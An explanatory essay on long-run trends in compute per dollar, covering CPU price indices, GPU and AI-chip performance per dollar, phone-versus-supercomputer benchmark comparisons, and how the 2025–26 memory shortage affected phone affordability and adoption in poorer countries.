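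Byrne and colleagues offer two explanations for the fixed prices. Intel may have given large customers unpublished discounts, or it may have charged full price for old chips and sold few of them. In either case, the list price of an old chip is a poor guide to what most buyers paid. The researchers therefore used only prices from each chip's first year on sale, and adjusted for quality with SPEC scores. Including prices from later years reduced the estimated rate of decline for 2009–13 from 42 to 27 percent a year.

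However, the 42 percent figure comes from a hedonic regression, so it is not a rate of change in compute per dollar. The regression's exponent on speed was about 2.6 in most years after 2007, which means a chip that is 20 percent faster should cost about 1.2^2.6, or 1.6, times as much. If it sells at the old price, the hedonic index falls 38 percent, while the price per unit of speed falls only 17 percent. The index therefore falls faster than the price of speed for these desktop chips, whereas it fell more slowly in Oliner's mainframe data, where the exponent was 0.76.

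The same study's data allow a rough estimate of compute per dollar. Performance on SPEC's rate measure rose 29 percent a year between 2004 and 2013. At constant prices, a unit of speed would have become 22 percent cheaper each year, almost exactly what Coyle and Hampton found on their rate measures for 2005–15. The average list price of new chips with SPEC scores also fell 11 percent a year, which would raise the decline to 31 percent. Part of that price fall probably came from a change in which chips people tested, because the average launch price of chips without SPEC scores fell only from $198 in 2000–04 to $170 in 2010–13. A reasonable estimate for desktop chips running many jobs at once is therefore a decline of 20 to 30 percent a year.

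Flamm disputes the finding that quality-adjusted prices kept falling as fast as before. His index of Intel's list prices fell 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, but only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argues that a regression needs to include features that affect a chip's manufacturing cost, such as memory and power use, as well as its speed. In a simulated market where the true price decline was $10, a regression that used speed alone estimated it at $75.

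The objection is serious for a hedonic index, but Flamm's alternative also has a problem. His regression gives each family of chip designs a separate price level. When Intel introduces a faster design at the same price as the old one, the regression attributes the difference to the design instead of counting it as a price decline. With fixed list prices, the index then has little decline left to measure, which may be why it fell 2.3 percent a year, almost as slowly as his matched-model index. Byrne and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced SPEC scores with technical features. Their regression then implied that chips didn't improve between 2010 and 2013, although measured performance kept rising.

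Flamm's other evidence for a slowdown doesn't depend on Intel's price lists. An index of Korean export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose about 2 percent a year until 2016. Intel had introduced a new manufacturing technology every two years, but took about five years to replace the one it introduced in 2014. Its chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. This evidence fits the slower growth that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015.

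### A rough sum for four decades

Combining Nordhaus's rates with Coyle and Hampton's gives an estimate for most of the period since 1985. For 1985–2005, Nordhaus's logarithmic declines of 74.3 and 60.8 percent a year produce:

e^(10 × 0.743 + 10 × 0.608) = e^13.5 ≈ 700,000

For 2005–2022, Coyle and Hampton's average rates produce:

10^(10 × 0.090 + 7 × 0.014) ≈ 10

Multiplying the 700,000-fold fall by the tenfold fall suggests that computing became about 7 million times cheaper in 37 years. But the first figure is for complete computers, including running costs, while the second is for processor chips alone. If the processor's share of a computer's price halved after 2005, for example, compute per dollar for the whole machine rose only fivefold.

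Both factors are uncertain for other reasons. The four SPEC measures range from about 3-fold to 28-fold for 2005–2022. According to AI Impacts, an earlier version of Nordhaus's study found that compute per dollar had grown around 80 percent a year since 1980. Over 20 years, that is an increase of about 130,000-fold rather than 700,000-fold. The total could therefore be anywhere from well under 1 million to close to 20 million.

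The timing is much less doubtful. By the central estimates, nearly six of the seven orders of magnitude came before 2005. A comparison between a 1985 computer and a current one therefore mostly measures progress from the first half of the period, so the average growth rate it gives is a poor guide to how fast processors have improved since 2005.

### Graphics and AI chips

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images for games. From around 2010, researchers increasingly used them for AI, because most of the computation in AI models is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split among those units. Google, Amazon and others have since designed chips specifically for AI.

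The research group Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total spent on them, so the most popular chips count most. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

That growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A buyer who stayed with the older H100 got only about 25 percent more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023. Because the data cover just one major change of generation, the 49 percent rate could be quite different over a slightly longer or shorter period. But a longer comparison gives it some support. According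 to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also roughly 49 percent growth a year.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that Nvidia released through 2025. The chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62 percent a year and their prices rose 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year. The speed-per-dollar calculation leaves out about a third of the chips because the researchers couldn't find their prices. They also didn't adjust for inflation. Epoch AI's rate without that adjustment is 45 percent, so the two studies' results are closer than they first appear.

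The table compares these results with Coyle and Hampton's for graphics chips, treating their rates as base-10 logarithms, like the ones for processors.

| Study | Chips | Type of arithmetic | Yearly rise in compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–15 | 32-bit | 39% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–22 | 32-bit | 20% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–25 | 32-bit | 31% |
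| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–25 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI | AI chips bought in 2023–25 | Adjusted for number of bits | 49% |

Part of the variation comes from which chips and units each study included. In 2017, Nvidia added Tensor Cores, special units for multiplying tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues count them as soon as they appear. Two earlier Epoch AI studies, which tracked them separately from the ordinary units and covered a wider range of devices, found growth of about 30 percent a year for both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

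All of these figures use the theoretical peak speeds that manufacturers publish, not benchmark results. A program reaches the peak only if data arrive from memory fast enough. In the Nvidia data, memory speed per dollar grew only about 8 percent a year, so a program that spends most of its time waiting for data has gained far less speed per dollar than the table shows.

Prices are also hard to compare. Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI valued them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that measure, one of Google's chips offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin, and outside customers who rent Google's chips also pay a margin.

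### How lower precision raises the figures

The precision of a number is how many bits a chip uses to store it. A 16-bit number is less exact than a 32-bit one, but it takes up half the memory and needs simpler circuits. Halving the number of bits usually makes a chip roughly twice as fast. Many AI models work well with low precision, so Nvidia added fast 16-bit arithmetic to its chips, then 8-bit and then 4-bit.

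A speed comparison that ignores the change in number format can be badly misleading. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, a trend that people call Huang's law after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this gain is based on comparing 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the older chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the newer one. The newer figure also applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.

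Going from 16 bits to 4 should account for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros for another factor of two. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold, and the growth rate drops from 138 percent a year to about 84 percent, before accounting for the newer chip's higher price. Models that can use lower precision do benefit from it, but chip designers can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

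The 16-bit trend for Nvidia's chips includes a smaller version of the same effect. These chips had no dedicated 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the older ones. Their 41 percent rate therefore includes a one-time gain from the switch to 16 bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, which keeps the series consistent but understates what current chips can do for AI.

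Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits. For a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the result is 16,000 trillion either way. The adjustment is less exact for some recent chips. Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4 bits as with 8, so its result would be about 55 percent higher if calculated from the 4-bit speed.

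Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, but the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because the company now uses the space on the chip for AI. In 2025 AMD's best chip did 64-bit arithmetic about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's. On Nvidia's chips, compute per dollar has therefore fallen for simulations that need 64-bit precision while rising for AI.

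### The end of a single trend

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, predicted this kind of split. For decades, almost everyone used similar general-purpose processors. Sales paid for better chips, which in turn attracted more buyers. Specialized chips were faster at particular jobs, but general-purpose processors soon caught up, so few companies thought it worth spending millions of dollars to design a specialized chip.

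When general-purpose processors improve more slowly, the owner of a specialized chip has much longer to recover the cost of designing it. Suppose the specialized chip starts out five times as fast per dollar as a general-purpose processor and never improves. General-purpose processors catch up in about four years if they improve 48 percent a year, but need about 17 years if they improve 10 percent a year.

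Thompson and Spanuth described the actual slowdown with these two growth rates, 48 percent a year for 2000–04 and less than 10 percent since 2008. Both rates came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose processor index largely missed the effect of Intel's fixed list prices, so they probably overstate the slowdown. Their argument doesn't need such a sharp slowdown, because growth of 20 to 30 percent a year would still give a specialized chip a lead of about six to nine years.

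They expected the split to reinforce itself. Customers who switch to specialized chips no longer help pay for better general-purpose ones, and a new chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2018. Computing would then have a "fast lane" for jobs important enough to get their own chips and a "slow lane" for the rest. Later data fit this prediction fairly well. From 2015 to 2022, the price per unit of speed fell 3 to 9 percent a year for ordinary processors, depending on the SPEC measures used, and about 17 percent a year for GPUs.

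The overall rate at which computing gets cheaper now depends on how much of it runs on each type of chip. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 5 percent of all computing by 2022, the combined price fell about 4 percent a year after 2015. If they did half, it fell about 17 percent a year.

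## What comparisons of phones with old supercomputers and PCs measure

Popular comparisons usually set one phone against one famous old machine instead of using a long data series. The 1985 Cray-2, which ran at 1.9 gigaflops, is a common choice. Published estimates put an iPhone anywhere from about as fast as the Cray-2 to more than 5,000 times as fast, and the highest estimate isn't for the newest phone. Most of the variation comes from differences in what people counted.

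### The Cray-2 and the iPhone

The table shows four published comparisons, including one for an iPad.

| Device | Speed used, in gigaflops | Multiple of the Cray-2 | What the speed covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad 2 (2011) | 1.5 to 1.65 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Main processor, estimated from a benchmark run |
| iPhone 5 (2012) | 5.1 | 2.7 | Probably the main processor's peak |
| iPhone 12 (2020) | 11,000 | 5,800 | AI processor, low-precision peak |
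| iPhone 17 (2025) | 2,073 | 1,091 | Graphics chip, 32-bit peak |

The iPhone 5 ratio of 2.7 comes from Experts Exchange, a website for technology professionals, which published only the ratio. It implies a speed of about 5.1 gigaflops for the phone. PhoneArena's *A modern smartphone or a vintage supercomputer* gives 76.8 gigaflops for the graphics chip alone in the iPhone 5s, released a year later. That is 40 times the Cray-2's speed, so the ratio of 2.7 almost certainly leaves out the graphics chip.

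Adobe's *Fast-forward* put the iPhone 12's speed at 11 teraflops, or 11 trillion operations per second, and rounded the ratio of that speed to the Cray-2's down to 5,000. Apple advertised 11 teraflops for the phone's Neural Engine, a processor that runs AI models with low-precision arithmetic. The Cray-2 worked with 64-bit numbers, so the two speeds describe very different work. Adobe also calculated that a Cray-2 as fast as the phone would cover 80,000 square feet and weigh 27.5 million pounds. Both figures are 5,000 times those of the real machine, so they are no more reliable than the ratio.

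BGR took its iPhone 17 figure from an estimate by the comparison site NanoReview. LoveMyTool's *Your Smartphone vs. a 1985 Supercomputer* (2026) gives a similar speed for the iPhone 16 Pro and specifies that it is for 32-bit arithmetic. A phone reaches such speeds only with its graphics chip.

The iPhone 17's graphics chip delivers 2,073 gigaflops, about a thousand times the Cray-2's 1.9. Hackaday reported that the phone has only "slightly more" than the Cray-2, apparently because the writer misread 2,073 as about 2, and several readers pointed out the error. The graphics chip works much like the Cray's vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers, but the article contrasted those specialized processors with the phone's general-purpose processor.

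The figures for the iPhone 16 Pro and iPhone 17 are comparable with each other, but not with those for the iPhone 5 or iPhone 12. Someone who read the ratios as a trend would conclude that iPhones became five times slower between 2020 and 2025. Even the ratio of 1,091 is too high for scientific work that needs 64-bit precision, because consumer graphics chips are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic or can't do it at all.

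### Peak speed and measured speed

The Cray-2's 1.9 gigaflops is also a peak speed, which a machine reaches only if its arithmetic units are busy on every clock cycle. The earlier Cray-1 ran at 80 megahertz and could produce two results per cycle, so its peak was 160 million FLOPS. PhoneArena found that the iPhone 5s was nearly 1,000 times as fast as the Cray-1, but it gave the Cray-1's speed as 80 million FLOPS, which seems to be just the clock rate. With the correct peak of 160 million, the ratio is 480.

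Testers can avoid much of this confusion by running the same benchmark on both machines. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, did so in 2011 with Linpack, a benchmark he created that times how long a computer takes to solve a large set of linear equations. According to insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011), his team tested one of the iPad 2's two cores and estimated that both together would reach 1.5 to 1.65 gigaflops. The University of Tennessee's *Small and Powerful* reported that this would match a four-processor Cray-2. This is the fairest of the Cray-2 comparisons in the table, although the two-core figure is an estimate.

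Getting that speed out of an iPad took expert work. Dongarra and Luszczek (2012), in *Anatomy of a Globally Recursive Embedded LINPACK Benchmark*, explain that Apple's mathematics library didn't work for them and that ordinary compilers produced slow code. They ran small tests to learn how the chip's memory worked, then wrote a program that generated instructions to suit it. A typical app would have run more slowly. Cray owners also tuned their programs by hand, so the effort doesn't make the comparison unfair.

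The choice of numerical precision and the use of peak speeds can change the result of a comparison, even for one processor design. Dongarra and Luszczek list the ARM Cortex-A9, a common design in phones and tablets of the time, at 2 gigaflops. Siemens (2012) gave a dual-core version a theoretical peak of 12.8 gigaflops with 32-bit numbers. The lower figure is probably for 64-bit numbers, which the Linpack code used. The same kind of chip could therefore appear to match the speed of a Cray-2 or to be nearly seven times as fast.

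### The Cray-1 and the Raspberry Pi, program by program

Roy Longbottom tested large computers for the British government before it accepted them from manufacturers, including a Cray-1 in 1979. Longbottom, in *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*, compares that machine with several Raspberry Pi boards, which use the same family of processors as phones. He used three old benchmarks:

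- Livermore Loops consists of 24 short calculations from a US nuclear weapons laboratory.
- Linpack is the equation solver that Dongarra ran on the iPad.
- Whetstone contains simple calculations of the kind found in programs of the 1960s.

The table shows speeds in megaflops on a single core, with the multiple of the Cray-1's speed in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Cray-1 (1978) | Raspberry Pi 1 (2012) | Raspberry Pi 400 (2020) | Mid-priced phone (2021) |
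|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore Loops, average | 11.9 | 55 (4.6) | 938 (79) | 1,468 (123) |
| Linpack | 27 | 42 (1.6) | 1,337 (50) | 1,986 (74) |
| Whetstone | 6 | 94 (15.7) | 573 (96) | 905 (151) |

The first Raspberry Pi was between 1.6 and 16 times as fast as the Cray-1, depending on the program. The Cray did relatively well on Linpack because it could pass the result of a multiplication straight to an addition. It did poorly on the ordinary Whetstone test, which handles numbers one at a time and makes little use of vector processors. Longbottom also wrote a vector version of Whetstone for the Cray-1. On that version the Cray reached 47 megaflops, and the Pi 400's lead fell from 96-fold to 25-fold with 64-bit numbers.

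The Cray-1's speed also varied widely within Livermore Loops, from 1.2 megaflops on its slowest loop to 82.1 on its fastest, while the phone's ranged from 514 to 1,620 megaflops. The phone's slowest result was about 430 times the Cray's slowest, but its fastest was only 20 times the Cray's fastest. Much of the progress since 1978 has come from processors that run hard-to-speed-up programs well.

The same pattern appears in Longbottom's results for the Cray-2. One core of the Pi 400 was about 100 times as fast as the Cray-2 on the ordinary Whetstone test, but only 8 times as fast on the vector version. The 2021 phone was 180 times as fast on the ordinary test. These ratios are well below the iPhone 17's ratio of 1,091, partly because they leave out the graphics chip and the other cores.

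The phone gained less from using all its cores than its specifications would suggest. On a test designed to approach maximum speed, its eight cores together were only about three times as fast as one. A monitoring app showed two of the cores running at 768 megahertz during the test, far below their normal speed. A peak figure calculated by multiplying one core's speed by eight would be much too high.

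The Cray-1's benchmark results are somewhat uncertain. Longbottom estimated its Whetstone speed in megaflops from results for a later Cray. He gives its Linpack speed as 27 megaflops, while MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* gives 14 for a Cray-1 in 1977. Better compilers may explain the difference.

These errors are small compared with the change in price. The Cray-1 cost $7 million in 1978, and the first Raspberry Pi cost about $70 with a case, power supply and memory card. Before adjusting for inflation, compute per dollar rose 160,000-fold on Linpack, 460,000-fold on Livermore Loops and 1.6 million-fold on Whetstone. Over 34 years, these increases correspond to logarithmic growth rates of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.42 a year.

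The results also support what Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, told KQED: that the Cray-1 was roughly equivalent to the first iPhone. That phone had a slower version of the processor in the first Raspberry Pi, so its speed on programs like these would have been in the same range as the Cray's.

### The PC AT and a $60 phone

Oks's comparison of a phone with the PC AT avoids the problems of supercomputers and graphics chips, but its speeds are rougher. His figure of 900,000 instructions per second is the usual rating for the PC AT's Intel 80286 processor at its original clock rate of 6 megahertz. His figure for the phone, "billions of calculations per second", is vaguer and may be based only on the clock rate of its cores.

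A reasonable guess is that one core of a $60 phone executes 3 billion instructions per second. In Dave Plummer's Dhrystone tests, a Raspberry Pi 4B scored more than 5,000 times as high as the VAX-11/780, which is conventionally rated at 1 million instructions per second. The Pi's score is therefore equivalent to over 5 billion instructions per second, but a very cheap phone may have slower cores. At 3 billion, the phone would deliver 50 million instructions per second per dollar, compared with 46 instructions per second per dollar for the PC AT.

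That is about a 1.1 million-fold increase, or a logarithmic rate of 0.34 a year. The next table shows how the improvement changes with the phone's speed and price.

| Phone's speed, in instructions per second | At $30 | At $60 | At $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 720,000 | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| 3 billion | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 540,000 |
| 10 billion | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 1.8 million |

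The highest result is 40 times the lowest, but the growth rate only ranges from 0.30 to 0.39 a year. The 2026 rise in phone prices has an even smaller effect. In The Next Web's example, a phone went from $50 to $120, which reduces compute per dollar by a factor of 2.4 and lowers the 41-year growth rate by about 0.02.

### What one speed number omits

Speed figures leave out some things that would favor the old machine. For a supercomputer, the most important is memory. A former Cray employee who commented on Hackaday argued that the processor mattered less than the memory and input-output systems that kept it supplied with data. He quoted a description of the Cray-2 that lists 128 memory banks, each with two million 64-bit words, or about 2 gigabytes in total. An iPhone 17's peak speed is 1,091 times as high as the Cray-2's, but its memory is only four times as large.

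The Cray-2's memory could also deliver 64 gigabits, or 8 gigabytes, per second. Longbottom's results allow a rough comparison with his 2021 phone. One of his tests did two calculations on each 4-byte number, then wrote the result back to main memory. The phone's eight cores managed 2,442 megaflops on this test, so the data traffic was:

2,442 million / 2 × 8 bytes ≈ 9.8 gigabytes per second

That is barely more than the Cray-2's maximum. When the phone did 32 calculations on each number and kept the data in its cache, it ran about 14 times as fast. The former Cray employee suspected that a few programs might still run about as well on a Cray-2 as on a phone's main processor. The memory figures make this plausible for programs that move a lot of data and do little arithmetic. Newer phones have faster memory, so this is probably true of fewer programs now.

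Scientists who used the Cray-2 knew that its peak speed was a poor guide to its actual performance. Simmons and Wasserman (1990), in *Performance Comparison of the CRAY-2 and CRAY X-MP/416 Supercomputers*, tested it at Los Alamos National Laboratory with the laboratory's own programs. They examined how its memory and software affected the results.

Reliability and input-output also mattered to buyers. The Cray-2 stored eight extra bits with every word to correct memory errors, which raised its cost but not its FLOPS. Longbottom reports that a CDC Cyber 205 supercomputer failed its first factory trial in 1981 because his input-output test exposed a design fault.

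Large computers also served many people. In a comment on Slashdot's *How a Cray-1 Supercomputer Compares to a Raspberry Pi*, a programmer recalled that hundreds or even thousands of researchers shared the computers at a Berkeley laboratory in the 1970s. They submitted thousands of jobs a day, and the laboratory charged them for each millisecond of processor time. A phone with the same measured speed could replace such a system only if it could also handle all the jobs, tapes and printouts.

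Other omissions make the old machines look cheaper than they were, which understates the phone's advantage. The Berkeley laboratory employed operators to load tapes, programmers to maintain the operating system and at least two engineers to repair the equipment. The purchase price includes none of their pay. Electricity is a smaller omission. The Cray-2 used 150 to 200 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost at most about $175,000 a year, or half a percent of a $32 million purchase price.

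A phone's price also covers a screen, battery, radio, camera and satellite navigation. Reisinger lists 1985 prices for a mobile phone, a fax machine, a navigation device, a portable CD player and a camcorder, totaling $20,835. Adding that to the PC AT's $19,400 would roughly double both the price of the old equipment and the improvement. This would raise the 41-year growth rate by less than 0.02 a year, and the result would no longer measure only the price of computing.

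Differences in software can favor either machine. A phone comes with an operating system and can run a wide range of free programs that nobody could buy in 1985. But newer software can use up much of the extra speed, as the Amiga 500's quick startup showed. The speed gain is clearer in programs that have changed little, such as the typesetting program TeX, which another Slashdot commenter found far faster on his current laptop than in 2000.

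### Choosing the machines

Comparing a supercomputer with a phone mixes the general progress of computers with the move from one of the most expensive machines of its time to a mass-market product. The table shows how much the choice of machines affects the apparent growth in speed.

| Machines compared | Years | Increase in speed | Logarithmic rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 and mid-priced phone, Livermore Loops | 1978–2021 | 123-fold | 0.11 |
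| PC and laptop, Livermore Loops | 1991–2021 | 2,300-fold | 0.26 |
| Cray-1 and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, Linpack | 1977–2013 | 2.4 billion-fold | 0.60 |

None of these three rates measures compute per dollar. The comparison between the Cray-1 and the phone shows the slowest growth because most of the improvement was in price. The comparison between the two supercomputers shows the fastest growth, but Tianhe-2 ran a version of Linpack designed for machines that combine many separate processors and memories, so its speed reflects how many processors the owner could afford as well as how good each one was.

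The comparison between personal computers is the most useful for ordinary buyers, because prices within that class changed much less. In Longbottom's data, single-core speed grew much faster before 2002 than after. The average speed on Livermore Loops rose from 0.6 megaflops in 1991 to 187 in 2002, a logarithmic rate of 0.52 a year, and then to 1,387 in 2021, a rate of only 0.11 a year. Newer vector instructions raised the 2021 laptop's speed to 4,273 megaflops, and running four copies at once raised the total to 13,500. For someone who can use all of the laptop's cores and instructions, speed therefore increased about 22,000-fold over 30 years, or 0.33 a year.

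Starting from a supercomputer exaggerates the rise in compute per dollar. If the Cray-2 cost $32 million in 1985, its price was about $103 million in 2026 dollars, while an iPhone 17 costs about $800. Multiplying that price ratio by the speed ratio of 1,091 shows compute per dollar rising about 140 million-fold, compared with 1.1 million-fold from the PC AT to the $60 phone. The supercomputer in Nordhaus's data cost 34 times as much per unit of speed as a personal computer. If the Cray-2 carried a similar premium, removing it would reduce the rise to about 4 million-fold. This is much closer to the PC AT result, although the Cray-2 comparison counts FLOPS and the PC AT comparison counts instructions.

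The Cray-2's price is also uncertain. The $32 million that Reisinger reported came from WebpageFX, a marketing company. Everything Everywhere's *Supercomputers and the Evolution of Computing Power* gives $16 million, though it also dates the machine to 1979. The two figures could be the same price in dollars of different years, since $16 million in 1985 was worth about $32 million in 2010. If so, adjusting the $32 million for inflation again would double the apparent improvement.

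The comparison with the PC AT has the same problem to a lesser degree. The PC AT was among the best computers an affluent household could buy, while the phone is among the cheapest on sale. If a basic home computer in 1985 had cost $300 and run at a quarter of the PC AT's speed, it would have delivered five times as much computing per dollar. Measured from that computer, the improvement would be about 220,000-fold instead of 1.1 million-fold, and the growth rate would be 0.30 a year instead of 0.34.

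Comparing different classes of computer is most useful for measuring how long a given speed takes to reach cheaper machines. Longbottom found that the first PC to match the Cray-1's average on Livermore Loops had a 100-megahertz Pentium processor from 1994, 16 years after the 1978 date he gives for the Cray. On Linpack, that PC was less than half as fast as the Cray-1. In 2012, the $70 Raspberry Pi beat the Cray-1 on all three benchmarks.

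## What cheaper computing does and does not show about the spread of a technology

Oks used the million-fold rise in compute per dollar from the PC AT to a $60 phone to argue that cheap computing has reached the world's poor. Getting from this fact about machines to that claim about people takes five steps, and each needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What a benchmark comparison adds |
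|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar rises | Benchmark scores and prices | The speeds |
| A useful device becomes affordable | The price of the cheapest device that runs the programs people want, the cost of using it, and incomes | Whether a cheap device is fast enough |
| People obtain the device | Surveys of ownership | Nothing |
| People use it | Surveys of use, network traffic | Nothing |
| Output or welfare changes | Productivity statistics, or comparisons of similar people with and without the device | Nothing |

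The spread of a technology can stall at any step after people can afford it. A family may have the money for a phone but no signal, own one without knowing how to get online, or spend hours a day online without becoming any better off.

### The price of speed and the price of a phone

Speed is only part of what a phone buyer pays for. In simplified form:

entry price = other costs + speed needed × price per unit of speed

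The entry price is the price of the cheapest useful device. Besides the processor, it includes the screen, battery, radio, memory, assembly, taxes and the seller's margin.

Suppose a $50 phone contains a $15 processor. If the price per unit of speed fell a thousandfold and nothing else changed, the processor would cost 1.5 cents and the phone just over $35, a saving of 30 percent. But the speed that people need usually rises too. If speed becomes ten times cheaper but apps need ten times as much of it, the processor still costs $15 and the phone still costs $50. Coyle and Hampton point out that demand for computing has grown along with the capability of the hardware, partly because of software "bloat".

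The price of an entry-level handset that can go online has changed little after inflation. TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People* reports estimates from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, that the median price in low- and middle-income countries was $46 in 2022, $50 in 2023 and $54 in 2024. The 2024 price was 12.5 percent higher than in 2020, but US consumer prices rose about 21 percent over those four years, so the handset became only about 7 percent cheaper in real terms. If phone processors improved at around 15 percent a year, like the PC and server chips in the studies by AI Impacts and by Coyle and Hampton, a unit of speed became more than 40 percent cheaper in the same period.

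Handsets still became more affordable, because incomes rose. The price of an entry-level handset fell three percentage points, to 15.6 percent of monthly GDP per capita. On a chart of phone adoption, a gain in affordability from higher incomes would look the same as one from cheaper chips.

### The memory shortage of 2025–26

The cheapest phones then became much more expensive because of a memory shortage, not because of their processors. Willison (2026), in *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics*, summarizes the explanation in Oks's essay. Only three large companies still make memory chips, and at any one time they can process a fixed number of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. Until recently, the type of memory used with AI chips took 2 percent of this capacity, but it is expected to take 20 percent by the end of 2026. That would leave about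 18 percent less for phones, PCs and everything else.

GSMA, citing data from Counterpoint Research, reports that memory cost more than twice as much in the first quarter of 2026 as it had two quarters earlier, and that prices rose another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter. Together, these increases multiplied the price by at least 3.6. In a compatible estimate, the research firm Omdia warned that the memory in a phone priced under $100 could cost about $70 in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $14 a year earlier, according to TechNews' *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (2026).

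If manufacturers passed on the whole $56 and nothing more, a $50 phone would cost $106. The Next Web reports that $50 phones now sell for $120 or more, which is in the same range. Manufacturers can also absorb some of the cost or put less memory in the phone, so the increase must vary between models. GSMA says entry-level prices have risen sharply but doesn't give a percentage. The shortage clearly raised the price of the cheapest phones, and some probably cost at least twice as much as before, but the typical increase is uncertain.

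Sales figures fit this account. TechSpot's *The memory crisis is killing off sub-$100 smartphones* (2026) reports that U.S. sales of phones under $100 fell 64 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while total smartphone sales fell 5 percent. The 64 percent figure overstates the loss of buyers, because a phone whose price rises from $95 to $105 leaves the category even if the same person buys it. Patel's *Africa smartphone market shrinks as memory costs bite* (2026) reports that Africa's smartphone market as a whole shrank 12 percent in the first quarter. Transsion, the continent's largest smartphone seller and the maker of the phone in Oks's example, sold fewer phones in the first half of the year but expected sharply higher profits because it had raised prices, according to Li's *Transsion raises phone prices to offset memory-chip inflation and weaker shipments* (2026).

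Cheap phones suffered most because memory makes up so much of their cost. In the first quarter of 2026, memory accounted for more than 64 percent of the component cost of phones under $99, according to Omdia figures in *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Omdia forecast that shipments of phones under $400 would fall more than 22 percent in 2026. It expected shipments of phones above $400 to grow 5.7 percent (Rao, *Thanks, AI companies*, 2026). Africa is especially exposed because phones under $100 still make up 30 percent of its phone imports (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Smartphone : l'Afrique, dernier marché où le téléphone à moins de 100 dollars*, 2026).

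### Who owns a phone and who is online

The most recent worldwide figures on ownership and use come from ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

| | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | 84% | Over 95% | 57% |
| Use the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| Live within reach of a 5G network | 59% | 86% | 4% |

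In low-income countries, far more people own a phone than use the internet. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) shows the same gap in Africa, where 66 percent owned a phone and 36 percent were online. Some phones can only make calls, and some people use theirs only for calls. The share of people who both own a phone and use the internet is smaller than these figures suggest, because some internet users borrow a phone, for example from a parent.

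People who get online in poor countries also use the internet less than those in rich countries. Average mobile traffic per subscription is 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 gigabytes in high-income ones. User counts don't measure this difference, because someone who checks messages once a week and someone who works online all day each count as one user.

GSMA estimates that 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025. ITU's figure of 6.3 billion people online in 2026 also includes those who use a shared phone or a computer. GSMA found that another 3.1 billion people live within range of a mobile broadband network but don't use it. BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier*, which covers GSMA's report from the previous year, breaks down a group of the same size. About 2 billion of them had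 no device that could go online. The other third, roughly a billion people, already had one, so a cheaper phone would not solve the problem for them.

For many of the others, it might. GSMA estimates that at the end of 2025 an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of their average monthly income, and 76 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa. Semafor's *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa's connectivity, report says* gives the previous report's figure for the region as 87 percent, so phones seem to have been getting more affordable before memory costs pushed up prices.

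National averages understate how hard it is for poor people to buy a phone. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that an entry-level phone in Sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024, or 26 percent of monthly GDP per capita. The poorest fifth would have to spend a much larger share, 76 or 87 percent.

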